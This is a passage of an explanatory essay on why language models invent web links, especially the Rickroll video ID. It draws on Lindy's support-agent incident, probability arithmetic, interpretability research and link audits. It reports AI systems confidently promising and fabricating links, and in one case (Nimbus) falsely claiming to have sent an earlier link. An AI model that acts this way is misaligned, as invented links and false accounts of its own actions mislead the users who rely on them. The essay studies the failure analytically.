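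Some experimental evidence suggests that variety helps. Wei and colleagues trained a second set of models on varied copies of each biography, which another language model had reworded without changing the facts. They then gave the models only a person's name and tested whether they could supply a detail, such as the person's university. At high levels of repetition, the larger model did better on this test if it had learned from the reworded versions than if it had learned from exact copies. With varied copies, a model seems to learn a fact it can use elsewhere rather than a particular passage.

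The comparison with the Rickroll is loose, because every version of a biography still connected the same name to the same university, which provided a stable cue. With the Rickroll, the topic changes from one prank to the next, and almost the only constant is the beginning of a YouTube address. If a model learns what the varied contexts have in common, as the models in *Hubble* appear to have done, it would learn to associate the ID with YouTube links in general. It could then recall the ID in almost any conversation that calls for a video. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it. One possible test would be to train one model on an ID with varied descriptions and another on the same ID with a single description.

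Woolf's list of popular Reddit links is a hint that variety matters. "Gangnam Style", the 2012 hit by the South Korean singer Psy, was near the top, and people who link to it usually say what it is. If only the number of repetitions mattered, there should also be stories of chatbots sending people to "Gangnam Style" instead of a tutorial, but there seem to be none. However, the list only covers submissions, and many Rickrolls are in the comments below them, so Astley's video could still be far ahead overall. A story about "Gangnam Style", or any other wrong video, would also be less likely to spread.

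## Why does the model write a link it does not have, and why this one?

Lindy's AI agent emailed the Rickroll to a customer who had asked for a tutorial. The company's founder, Flo Crivello, told TechCrunch, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that a language model predicts the most likely next text, so once it has written that a video follows, YouTube's address is the most likely continuation. "And then what's most likely after that?" he asked, implying that it was the Rickroll. Crivello is right about the mechanism, but he doesn't explain why the model wrote that a video followed when it had none, or why the customer's request had no apparent effect on which video it linked to.

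### From the promise to the video ID

Suppose that a customer asks for a video tutorial and gets this made-up reply:

```
Absolutely, here's a link to a video tutorial: https://www.youtube.com/watch?v=dQw4w9WgXcQ
```

The model can start its reply with "Unfortunately" and admit that there is no video. Once it has written "Absolutely", that admission would read strangely, and after "here's a link to" it would read even more strangely. The model can write all of these words without having an address. A person who types "here's a link" has usually found the page already, but the text doesn't show the search. A model that learns from such text learns that an address follows the phrase, but not that someone had to look up the address first.

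The colon then opens a link slot, a point where the text so far makes a web address likely. A placeholder such as "[insert link here]" would fit too, but finished emails and posts rarely contain one. Because the reply mentions a video, the address will probably start with `https://www.youtube.com/watch?v=`. The model can therefore predict every token up to the last equals sign with near certainty, even if it has no particular video to link to. The next token is the first that depends on the video. The model is unlikely to apologize at this point, because hardly any text on the web has an apology after half an address.

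*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence that models tend to finish what they have begun. It examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In one test, a misleading prompt got the model to start an answer it would normally refuse to give. The model tended to complete the sentence and object only at the start of the next one. A link often comes at the end of its sentence, so by the time the model reaches a natural place to reconsider, it has already written the whole address.

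The same paper reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often settled on candidates for the final rhyme before it wrote the first word of the line. A model could in principle also choose a video ID before it writes the sentence promising a link, rather than after. But planning a rhyme early helps because the line must lead up to it, whereas "here's a link to a video tutorial" works with any ID. Early planning would therefore help the model little here, though nobody seems to have checked.

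Writing one token at a time is also only part of the explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people produce one word at a time too. A model that gave a high probability to "We don't have a video yet" would write that sentence in the same way. The order of the tokens explains why a false promise is hard to abandon, but not why the model makes it.

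In code completion, the model doesn't promise a link before writing one. If a programmer types `https://www.youtube.com/watch?v=` and pauses, the assistant starts in the middle of the link, and an English sentence explaining that it doesn't know the video would break the program. It could suggest `VIDEO_ID`, a placeholder often used in technical documentation, but the link wouldn't work.

### A worked example

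All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the model's tokenizer divides the Rickroll's ID into the five pieces `dQw`, `4`, `w`, `9` and `WgXcQ`. After the equals sign, the model gives `dQw` a probability of 5 percent and divides the other 95 percent evenly among 950 other tokens, which get 0.1 percent each. If it writes `dQw`, it gives each of the four remaining pieces 99 percent. If it writes anything else, it has no memorized ID to continue, and at each of the next four steps it chooses among 1,000 equally likely tokens. The probabilities of a complete address are then:

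$$P(\text{the Rickroll})=0.05\times0.99^4\approx0.048$$

$$P(\text{one particular other ID})=0.001\times0.001^4=10^{-15}$$

The Rickroll is about 48 trillion times as likely as any single ID that starts with a different token. Even so, there are so many other IDs that if 100 customers asked for the tutorial, only about five would get the Rickroll. The other 95 or so would each get a different address, nearly always a dead one.

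This changes with the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more predictable when it is low and more varied when it is high. At temperature $T$, the program replaces each probability $P(x)$ with

$$P_T(x)=\frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The value for `dQw` goes from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the value for each of the others goes from 0.001 to 0.000001. All 950 others together now come to only 0.00095, so `dQw` gets 0.0025 / 0.00345, or 72 percent. The remaining pieces of the ID become practically certain. Some systems always take the most likely token, which amounts to a temperature of zero, and with these numbers they would send every customer the Rickroll.

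A small change to the example reverses that result. Suppose another token, `a`, gets 6 percent, perhaps because many video IDs begin with it, and the remaining 89 percent is divided among 890 tokens as before. After `a`, the model again has no memorized ID to continue. The Rickroll is still by far the most likely complete address, but a system that always takes the top token would start with `a` and send every customer the same dead link.

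| Temperature | Chance of the Rickroll | Chance of the Rickroll if `a` gets 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 36% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 14% |
| Always the top token | 100% | 0% |

So a low temperature can make the Rickroll either much more common or impossible, depending on a difference of one percentage point at a single step. Real models, though, have memorized other video IDs too, and their probabilities are never so even.

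Nobody seems to have published a model's probabilities for a video ID, but some are available for other kinds of text. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a page on gwern.net, shows GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completing a measurement in metres, with a probability of 75.29 percent for "611" and 23.68 percent for "622", presumably because the training text contained both figures. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "611" would rise to about 91 percent. The model had learned both answers, but the temperature would largely determine whether anyone saw the second.

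A closer parallel is Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, a security firm's study of the passwords that language models make up. A password, like a video ID, is an opaque string. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations, at a temperature of 0.7. Common strength checkers would rate the results as excellent, but 18 of the 50 were this one:

```
G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w
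```

Irregular published all 50 passwords, and they look a lot like the worked example. Twenty-six began with a capital G followed by the same seven characters, `7$kL9#m`. The passwords varied mostly in the first character and the second half. Even at a temperature of 1.0, the highest Claude allows, the same password came up twice in ten attempts.

Any password will do, so Claude wasn't wrong in the way a model is when it sends a Rickroll. It is unclear whether Claude had seen that password in its training text or had put together a typical one. But the test shows that a current model can repeatedly give the same random-looking string when nothing in the request makes it a better choice than another.

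### Why doesn't the model say that it has no link?

According to Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, both stages of a model's training encourage it to guess. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers requests.

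Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will make some false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. The clearest case is what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from an estimator Alan Turing devised. When many items in a sample appear only once, there must be many more that don't appear at all, and the model has no information about those.

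Video IDs are even harder to guess than birthdays, which a blind guess gets right about once in 365 attempts. Kalai and colleagues add that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. The Rickroll's ID is also frequently mentioned, but a model may give it when asked for a different video.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain, which means replying that it doesn't know or that the thing doesn't exist. But developers judge their models by tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.90. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the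 tenth gave partial credit at best.

A model may make up an answer even when told not to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

This argument doesn't quite fit a request for a video that doesn't exist. No link can earn a point there, and the right answer is "We don't have a tutorial." The argument must also assume that a model trained to answer questions that have answers will keep answering when a question has none. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that models respond to made-up concepts much as they do to real but rare ones. If the same holds for links, a model would treat Lindy's nonexistent tutorial like an obscure one whose address it had never learned.

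Another reason may be that human raters reward confidence. In a common form of post-training, raters compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. The paper doesn't examine links, but a rater who didn't click on a link could easily prefer a reply that contained one.

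*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides the best experimental evidence that training controls this behaviour. The researchers further trained several copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, changing only how the training handled unfamiliar questions. On new multiple-choice questions, the less familiar the question, the closer each copy came to its own fixed pattern. One copy spread its answers evenly over A, B, C and D, while another divided them between B and C. When the researchers trained with rewards, one reward scheme led the model to guess at random on unfamiliar questions, and another led it to abstain.

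So a model can have a default answer for when it has nothing better, and developers can make it abstain by default instead. But the defaults in this experiment came from the later training, whereas the Rickroll most likely comes from the original training text. Choosing between four letters is also much simpler than writing a web address.

### Does the model detect that it doesn't know?

Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that decides whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group, the "can't answer" features, promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". This group appears to be active by default whenever somebody addresses the assistant. When the model recognizes a name, other features become active and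 suppress the "can't answer" group.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, so nothing suppressed the model's "can't answer" features, and it declined. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered. The researchers then artificially activated the familiar-name features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. It also named a sport without this intervention when the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Given the beginning of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it supplied "Pickleball". A coding assistant that completes a half-typed address may be in a similar situation, since no one has asked it a question that it could decline.

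Familiarity can also mislead the model. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment. The features for familiar names were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model probably answered because it recognized Karpathy's name, even though it had no paper of his to offer.

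The same mechanism might explain the Rickroll, but nobody has tested this on links. A company's support agent has instructions about the company's product, and the model has encountered YouTube and video tutorials many times. All of this might count as familiar and suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model doesn't have the video's ID, which it needs to write the link. However, Lindsey and colleagues studied the names of people, and it isn't clear that a product described in a prompt would activate the same features as a famous athlete.

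The findings about names have limits too. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. To get interesting effects, they had to change the features by far more than the features vary naturally. Activating the features for unknown names was apparently not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the network must be involved.

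However, an independent paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), also finds internal signals for whether a model recognizes the subject of a question. An earlier version of the paper reports that changing these signals can make a model decline questions about subjects it recognizes, or invent facts about subjects it doesn't.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, they conclude that a model's internal activity reflects whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. If they are right, this activity would not reveal the mistake when a model writes the Rickroll's ID, because the model is recalling something it has learned. A made-up dead link may be easier to detect, since the model has little to recall and its uncertainty might show.

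### Does post-training narrow the choice?

In the worked example, the Rickroll became more common when the model's probabilities became more concentrated. Post-training concentrates them too. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compare base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the assistant versions. They measure the effective number of choices a model has per token, which they call the branching factor:

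$$B=\exp(\bar H)$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy per token, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 10. In the first version of the worked example, the model's branching factor is about 820 for the first token of the ID and about 1.1 for each remaining token of the Rickroll's ID.

Yang and colleagues find that post-training reduces the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The effect is largest at the beginning of a response, where the branching factor can fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving the model hardly any choice about how to begin. They suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model had already learned. As evidence, they show that a base model's choices also narrow when they start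 its response with words typical of an assistant. "Absolutely, here's a link" is probably an opening of this kind, and a model that almost always starts by agreeing will reach the link slot more often.

Post-training's effect is less clear once the model starts writing the video ID. Yang and colleagues measured news stories, fiction, exam questions and other ordinary tasks, and we can infer little about the first token of a video ID from an average over so many tokens. If post-training sharpens that choice too, it could act like a lower temperature, which favours the Rickroll in one version of the worked example and can eliminate it in the other.

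When models write fiction, they often fill an open slot, such as a character's name, in the same way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how models reuse certain names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models. It also cites research by Liu that traces the loss of variety to the part of post-training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. Training on example answers preserved variety. After the full process, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. That figure is hard to interpret, because a factual question often has only one right answer, which a good model should repeat. The reused names are better evidence, because a character can have any name.

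One proposed cause is that raters prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and attributes it more to raters' judgements than to any particular training method. Raters' preferences could make the Rickroll either more or less likely. A rater who glanced at the address would see a normal YouTube link, but one who clicked on it or recognized the ID would mark the response down. Nobody seems to have compared the probability of the Rickroll's ID before and after post-training, although both versions of many models are freely available.

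### Why doesn't the request steer the ID?

The request from Lindy's customer shaped most of the reply. The model had learned enough about how people describe tutorials to fit its words to the request. Only the video ID was unrelated to the request. Crivello's explanation doesn't account for this, because the "most likely" text should be the most likely given everything before it, including the request.

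Imagine an ideal model that exactly reproduces the proportions of its training text. Its probability of choosing a video $v$ after a request $r$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(v\mid r)=\frac{P(v)\,P(r\mid v)}{P(r)}$$

The first factor, $P(v)$, is the video's share of all the YouTube links in the training text. The second, $P(r\mid v)$, is the share of links to that video that come after text like this request.

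Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one YouTube link in 1,000 is the Rickroll, and that one Rickroll link in 10,000 is labeled as a software tutorial. Then one link in 10 million is a Rickroll labeled as a software tutorial. A genuine tutorial for some accounting program might make up one link in 100 million, nearly all of them labeled accurately. If a user asks for a tutorial for that program by name, the genuine video is much more likely than the Rickroll, because hardly any Rickroll links have been labeled as that tutorial. If the user asks about a product with no videos, the name doesn't match any link, so the model can rely only on "software tutorial", and the Rickroll is ten times as likely as the accounting tutorial.

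The thousands of genuine software tutorials would together still outnumber the Rickroll. But a real model has memorized few of their IDs, so when it starts writing one, it will probably produce a dead link. The formula also separates the Rickroll from "Gangnam Style", which has a high $P(v)$ but a tiny $P(r\mid v)$ for a request like this.

Real models also sometimes neglect part of a request that ought to matter. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes cases where a prompt contains two conditions and the answer is nearly the same as if it contained only one:

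$$P(y\mid A,B)\approx P(y\mid A)$$

A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), tested this with OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public. The researchers asked it for famous people who fitted two descriptions, such as an occupation and a race. Its answers matched the occupation but tended not to meet the other condition when a different group dominated the training text. For example, when asked for Black AI scientists, it often named people who weren't Black, because the text mentioned white AI scientists more often.

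For the Rickroll, $A$ would be "a YouTube link" and $B$ would be "a tutorial for this product". The comparison is imperfect because the model in the OLMo experiment could have satisfied both conditions, while Lindy's agent had no correct ID to find. Mishra's transcript might be a better match, because the correct ID was in the conversation.

Anyone with an open model could test how much the request matters. They would give the model requests for a cookery lesson, a film trailer and a tutorial for a made-up product, follow each with the same reply up to `watch?v=`, and compare the probability of the first token of the Rickroll's ID. If the probability barely changed, the ID would be a likely ending for YouTube links in general. If it were much higher for the made-up product, the lack of a better candidate would be the more important cause.

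## When is an invented link the Rickroll, and when is it a dead link?

As in the worked example, we can safely assume that a link with a random video ID is nearly always dead, because YouTube has tens of billions of videos but vastly more possible IDs. If a model without a search tool invents a video link that works, the ID almost certainly came from the model's memory.

### The odds of finding a video by accident

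A video ID has 11 characters, and each can be any of 64, so the number of possible strings is

$$64^{11}\approx7.4\times10^{19}$$

The research firm Omdia estimates that YouTube had 29 billion videos in December 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That is at least plausible, since YouTube announced earlier in 2025 that people had uploaded more than 20 billion videos and were adding over 20 million a day. Dividing the number of strings by 29 billion gives odds of about one in 2.5 billion that a random string leads to a video.

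A model could improve on these odds slightly by learning which characters can end an ID. An ID is a 64-bit number written in Base64, as *TubeCensus* explains, and each Base64 character holds six bits. The first ten characters hold 60 bits, which leaves four for the last one, so the last character has only 16 possible values, as Zuckerman (2023) points out in *How big is YouTube?* This rules out three quarters of all the strings. A model that had learned this pattern would hit a real video about once in 640 million attempts. The dead link for the multiplication lesson, `g_U6q3m6IbU`, does end in one of the 16 permitted characters, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

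Zuckerman and his colleagues have sampled YouTube by guessing IDs. According to TechSpot, they tested more than 18 trillion possible addresses and found just over 10,000 videos, or one for every 1.87 billion guesses. This implies that YouTube had about 10 billion videos, a reasonable figure for 2022, when they collected the data. They needed far fewer than 18 trillion requests. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) explain in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, so a single query can cover thousands of IDs.

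A chatbot that made up 1,000 permissible IDs a day would land on a real video about once in 1,700 years. All the world's chatbots together might invent enough links to do so occasionally, but the video would almost certainly be obscure, since the median video in Zuckerman's sample had 39 views. Combining pieces of real IDs wouldn't help a model either, because YouTube assigns IDs at random, so a string that resembles a real ID is no more likely to exist than any other.

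These figures also explain why a model has so few real IDs to draw on. In the sample that Zheng and colleagues describe, a video with 150 views has more views than two thirds of the videos. Hardly anyone posts links to videos with so few views, so their IDs can't appear in the training text often enough for a model to memorize them. When somebody asks for such a video, a model without a search tool can reply that it has no link, make up a dead one, or write the memorized ID of a different video.

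Academic references show a similar pattern. Rao and colleagues describe research by Algaba and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40 to 50 percent of the references existed, and about 90 percent of those were among the most-cited 10 percent of papers in their field.

### Sites where made-up numbers work

An unusually small share of possible YouTube IDs belong to real videos. On a site that numbers its pages in sequence, an invented link will usually lead to a real page, though not the right one. The blog post *Github Copilot suggesting links* tested several kinds of site in 2023 by pasting a link, typing `https://` on the next line and waiting for Copilot to suggest a related link.

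After a link to the blogger's own profile on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Copilot suggested `item?id=27847800`. The link worked, but it led to a random comment. Hacker News numbers its posts and comments in order, so a link in the right format works with nearly any number up to the latest one.

Copilot's suggestions for Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, were more convincing. The blogger pasted a link to a question about keeping content above the iPhone's keyboard, and Copilot suggested this:

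```
questions/1145850/how-to-get-height-of-iphone-keyboard
```

The number in the Stack Overflow link belongs to a real question on a somewhat similar problem, but the words after it (the slug) are not that question's title. The link still works because Stack Overflow finds a question by its number and ignores the slug. The blogger saw this more than once, and noticed that the invented slug made the page seem more relevant than it was. Stack Overflow has tens of millions of numbered posts, so Copilot is unlikely to have picked a similar question by chance. It had probably memorized the number and then made up a title to suit the pasted link.

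Links to *The Guardian* have no such number, and every word of the address must be right. The blogger expected Copilot to do well with them because the address contains the headline. But after a link to an August 2023 article about AI and breast cancer screening, Copilot suggested the same address with `technology` in place of `society`. That address looks sensible but never existed. After another *Guardian* link, Copilot suggested nothing.

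Amazon's links worked about 30 percent of the time. Most of them end in a string that a model can't work out from the title. For printed books, though, that string is usually the ten-digit ISBN, which also appears in library catalogues and on other booksellers' sites, so Copilot had more chances to memorize it than it would for most products. The five links that the blogger marked as good are all for books on software and end in ten-digit ISBNs.

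Invented citations can also point to real but unrelated scientific papers. Rao and colleagues cite an early report by Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), who asked ChatGPT about a medical topic and got five references with nonexistent titles. The references had ID numbers from PubMed, a database of medical research, that belonged to other papers. When they asked again, ChatGPT gave the same titles with different numbers, which also belonged to unrelated papers. PubMed's numbers run roughly in sequence, so ChatGPT did not need to remember those papers to produce their numbers.

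### One blogger's test of six models

The only comparison of several models seems to be an informal one from November 2024. A blogger asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running on the blogger's own computer, for a command to download a YouTube video with the program yt-dlp. The sample address in the command was the Rickroll's. The blogger then tried to get the same link from other models.

| Model | Result |
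|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The Rickroll, as the sample address in a command |
| Gemma 2 27B | The Rickroll |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | The Rickroll, with an incorrect explanation of what was wrong with the link |
| GPT-4o mini | The Rickroll |
| GPT-4o | A TED talk, then several other real videos, and eventually the Rickroll |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No link in chat, then a correctly labelled video, then the Rickroll in code |

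GPT-4o's first link was supposed to lead to a montage of "oddly satisfying" clips, but it led to a TED talk about body language. The blogger had not yet gotten GPT-4o to search the web, so by the arithmetic above, it must have memorized that video's ID. This was the same kind of mistake as a Rickroll, but with a less famous video. When the blogger later asked for several links from memory, four worked and one was dead. Some of the videos' titles had changed since the model learned them.

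The smaller models did much worse. When the blogger asked for various other links, GPT-4o mini and all the models on the blogger's computer produced gibberish, except when they produced the Rickroll. This fits the research on memorization, which found that larger models memorize more of their training text. A small model may have memorized the Rickroll's ID and almost no others, so its video links are either Rickrolls or dead. A larger model has memorized more real IDs, so it may well produce fewer Rickrolls, but some of its mistakes will be links to real but wrong videos, like the TED talk, which a user could easily take for a poor recommendation.

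The kind of request also seemed to matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wouldn't give the blogger a random video link in conversation. When the blogger then asked for code that would include one, Claude replied without opening the separate panel it normally used for code, and linked to a real video, which it described correctly. A simpler request did get code, which contained the Rickroll.

This might happen for at least two reasons. Developers train models to be careful mainly in conversation, and this caution may carry over less well to code. Programmers also use the Rickroll as a sample address, which is presumably why so many of its appearances are on GitHub. The sample address in the Llama command and the links on Claude Code's dummy page were only there for the user to replace. But the blogger both reworded the request and asked for code, and either change could have made the difference. With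 Qwen, adding a line break to the end of the prompt was enough to change the answer.

The test doesn't measure how often any of these models sends a Rickroll. The blogger was trying to get one, and kept rewording the request to GPT-4o and Claude until it worked. The table could list a model that wrote the link once in fifty attempts alongside one that wrote it every time. All six models are also long out of date.

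A newer but no more rigorous case comes from Outlier, a company that pays people to help train AI models. Its article *I asked an AI for a cat video* describes a model called Nimbus that sent the Rickroll to a user who had asked for a cat. The article compares Nimbus with GPT-5, so the test took place in August 2025 or later. When the user followed up, Nimbus gave a second address, with the ID `J---aiyznGQ`, as though it had sent that one before. Outlier calls this a hallucination, and the claim about the earlier link was false. But the ID belongs to "Keyboard Cat", another of YouTube's oldest memes, in which a cat appears to play an electronic keyboard. Apparently, a model can send the Rickroll even when it has memorized the ID of a suitable video.

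### Dead links make no headlines

Zuckerman became interested in the size of YouTube because of what he calls the "denominator problem". A count of hateful posts, for example, means little without the total number of posts. Lindy's four or five Rickrolls and all the other cases also lack a denominator.

The stories are also a biased sample of invented links. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a video that doesn't exist and, as in the worked example, about 50 get the Rickroll and 950 get a dead link. If one in ten people who get the Rickroll posts about it, and one in 1,000 who get a dead link does, there will be about five posts about the Rickroll and one about a dead link. Anyone judging by the posts would think the Rickroll was the usual outcome, although dead links were 19 times as common. These reporting rates are hypothetical, but the real ones must differ a great deal, because broken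 links are so ordinary on the web.

People complain about dead links, but mostly in places where they are looking for help. In *Why doesn't text-davinci-003 return valid YouTube or TikTok video hyperlinks?*, a second user of OpenAI's forum reports that the model always gave wrong addresses and that even the titles didn't seem to exist. But one of the titles, "Kid President's Pep Talk to Teachers and Students!", belongs to a real video from 2013. The model had apparently memorized the title without the ID. A newspaper wouldn't report this failure, but it is probably more typical than Lindy's.

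### What the audits count

Systematic audits avoid the bias towards funny stories, because they check every link. The two largest recent ones both date from 2026.

Rao and colleagues studied the answers ten models had given to 100 research questions, in Chinese and English, about finance, science and technology. A program extracted every web address, about 23,000 of them, and requested each page. (The paper's abstract gives 53,090, which seems to include models the researchers left out of the analysis.) A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page it can't find. If the request failed, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, and if it found none, it counted the address as hallucinated.

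By this measure, the rate of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for the research agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini agent also cited the most pages, about 113 per question, so a typical report contained around 15 addresses that had apparently never existed. Models without web search do far worse. Rao and colleagues cite a study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which only 40 to 70 percent of the addresses these models gave were valid.

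Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push them up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* examines 171,264 conversations donated by users of four chatbots, and sorts the cited addresses in much the same way. Among the links that ChatGPT's search tool returned, 2,566 led to missing pages with a copy in the archive, and 3,190 led to missing pages without one. The paper labels the second group hallucinated, but a search tool should rarely return a page that never existed, so most of those pages were probably real too. If all of them were, the archive had missed about 55 percent of the real pages that had disappeared.

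This makes the lowest rates in the earlier audit look doubtful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.8 percent of the links failed, and the archive lacked 38 percent of those pages. Gaps in the archive could account for all of the missing pages, so Claude may have invented very few addresses or none. For the Gemini agent, the archive lacked 72 percent of the pages whose links failed, which is harder to explain without invention. The two audits covered different pages, so the comparison is rough.

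For four of OpenAI's models, the archive had no copy of any page behind their failed links. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that the models made up every link, and the archive should indeed have had some of the pages if they had been real. But tracking tags, which OpenAI's search tools often add to the end of an address, may also explain the result. If the researchers looked up the addresses with the tags still attached, the archive may not have recognized them.

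Rao and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 168,021 addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in response to expert questions from 32 fields. About 8.2 percent of the links failed, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. According to an appendix, the researchers took these addresses from the data that accompanied the search tools' results, not from the text of the answers, so the 8.2 percent mainly reflects how many dead links the search tools returned rather than how many links the models invented.

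The study of donated conversations also tested newer models on 1,000 prompts. It labels as hallucinated 121 of the 6,790 search results cited by Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 4,364 for Grok 4.3 and one of 526 for GPT-5.3. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 8,930 addresses that had not come from the search tool. By the same test, fewer than 1 percent of these were hallucinated, a lower rate than for the addresses that had come from the tool. Many of the 8,930 were Wikipedia links, which are built from the article's title, so ChatGPT could get them right without having memorized each one.

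Neither audit could count Rickrolls, since both treat any address that loads as valid. They would probably miss dead YouTube links as well. For a video that doesn't exist, YouTube generally returns a normal page with a notice that the video is unavailable and a status code of 200. Web developers call this a soft 404. A program that checks only the status code would count a Rickroll, a TED talk about body language and a link with a gibberish video ID as working links.

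An audit has to examine the video itself to tell these apart. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) do something close to this in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, where three language models judge whether YouTube videos support the claims Gemini 2.5 Pro cited them for, across 11,943 claim-video pairs. A Rickroll cited as evidence for medical advice would presumably fail that test. But Gemini was working as a search system with videos to cite, whereas Lindy's agent had no tutorial to send.

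## Is the model making a joke?

People who send the Rickroll are nearly always joking, but there are at least three possible explanations when a language model sends it.

The first explanation is recall. When a model has to produce a video ID and has no better candidate, it writes the one it has memorized best, regardless of why people posted the Rickroll so often.

The second is imitation. A model's training text contains many pranks that use this link, so a model might continue a jokey conversation with another one. The text also contains programs and manuals that use the address as sample data, and a model writing a program might do the same. In the formula for the ideal model, recall depends on $P(v)$, the ID's share of all YouTube links, and imitation depends on $P(r\mid v)$, how often text like the request precedes that link.

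The third is a deliberate joke. The model can make one without finding anything funny, as long as it represents that the link leads to Astley's video and that the reader expects something else, and it chooses this ID partly because the reader will be surprised.

| Situation | Recall | Imitation | Deliberate joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is playful | Little change | More Rickrolls | More Rickrolls |
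| Code needs a sample address | Little change | More Rickrolls | Little change |
| The reader would see through the link | Little change | Perhaps fewer | Fewer Rickrolls |
| The model can't say what the ID leads to | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

Different explanations may be right for different cases. A support agent's email and a half-finished program have little in common apart from the link.

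### The Rickroll as sample data

Programmers were using the Rickroll's ID as sample data years before chatbots wrote code. WebKit's *branches/safari-602-branch* (2016) records a change to the browser engine behind Apple's Safari. At the time, some web pages still embedded YouTube videos in an outdated format, and WebKit converted their addresses to a newer one. An Apple engineer added tests for badly formed addresses, including one that checks whether WebKit turns the first of these into the second:

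```
http://www.youtube.com/v/dQw4w9WgXcQ&start=4
http://www.youtube.com/embed/dQw4w9WgXcQ?start=4&showinfo=0
```

Every test address in the change has the same ID, even one at `notyoutube.com`, which is there to check that WebKit leaves other sites alone. The tests only compare text, so nobody has to watch the video or gets pranked. Any valid ID would have worked, though the engineers may have enjoyed the reference.

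Manuals also use the Rickroll's video ID as an example. sphinxcontrib-youtube's *Getting started*, the guide to a tool for putting videos into documentation, uses it to show how to embed a YouTube video. Kent Maps Online uses it in "The Simplest Example" on its page about embedding videos, and Contentstack's *YouTubeVideo* uses it to show what a video ID looks like. ListenLayer's *YouTube Embed Test*, a page for checking whether software can track a video player, prints the song's title next to the ID, so the ID isn't meant to fool anyone.

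A model that learned from pages like these could put the Rickroll into a program for the same reason it names a sample user "John Smith". This is probably the best explanation for the links on Claude Code's dummy page, although their false descriptions look more like a prank.

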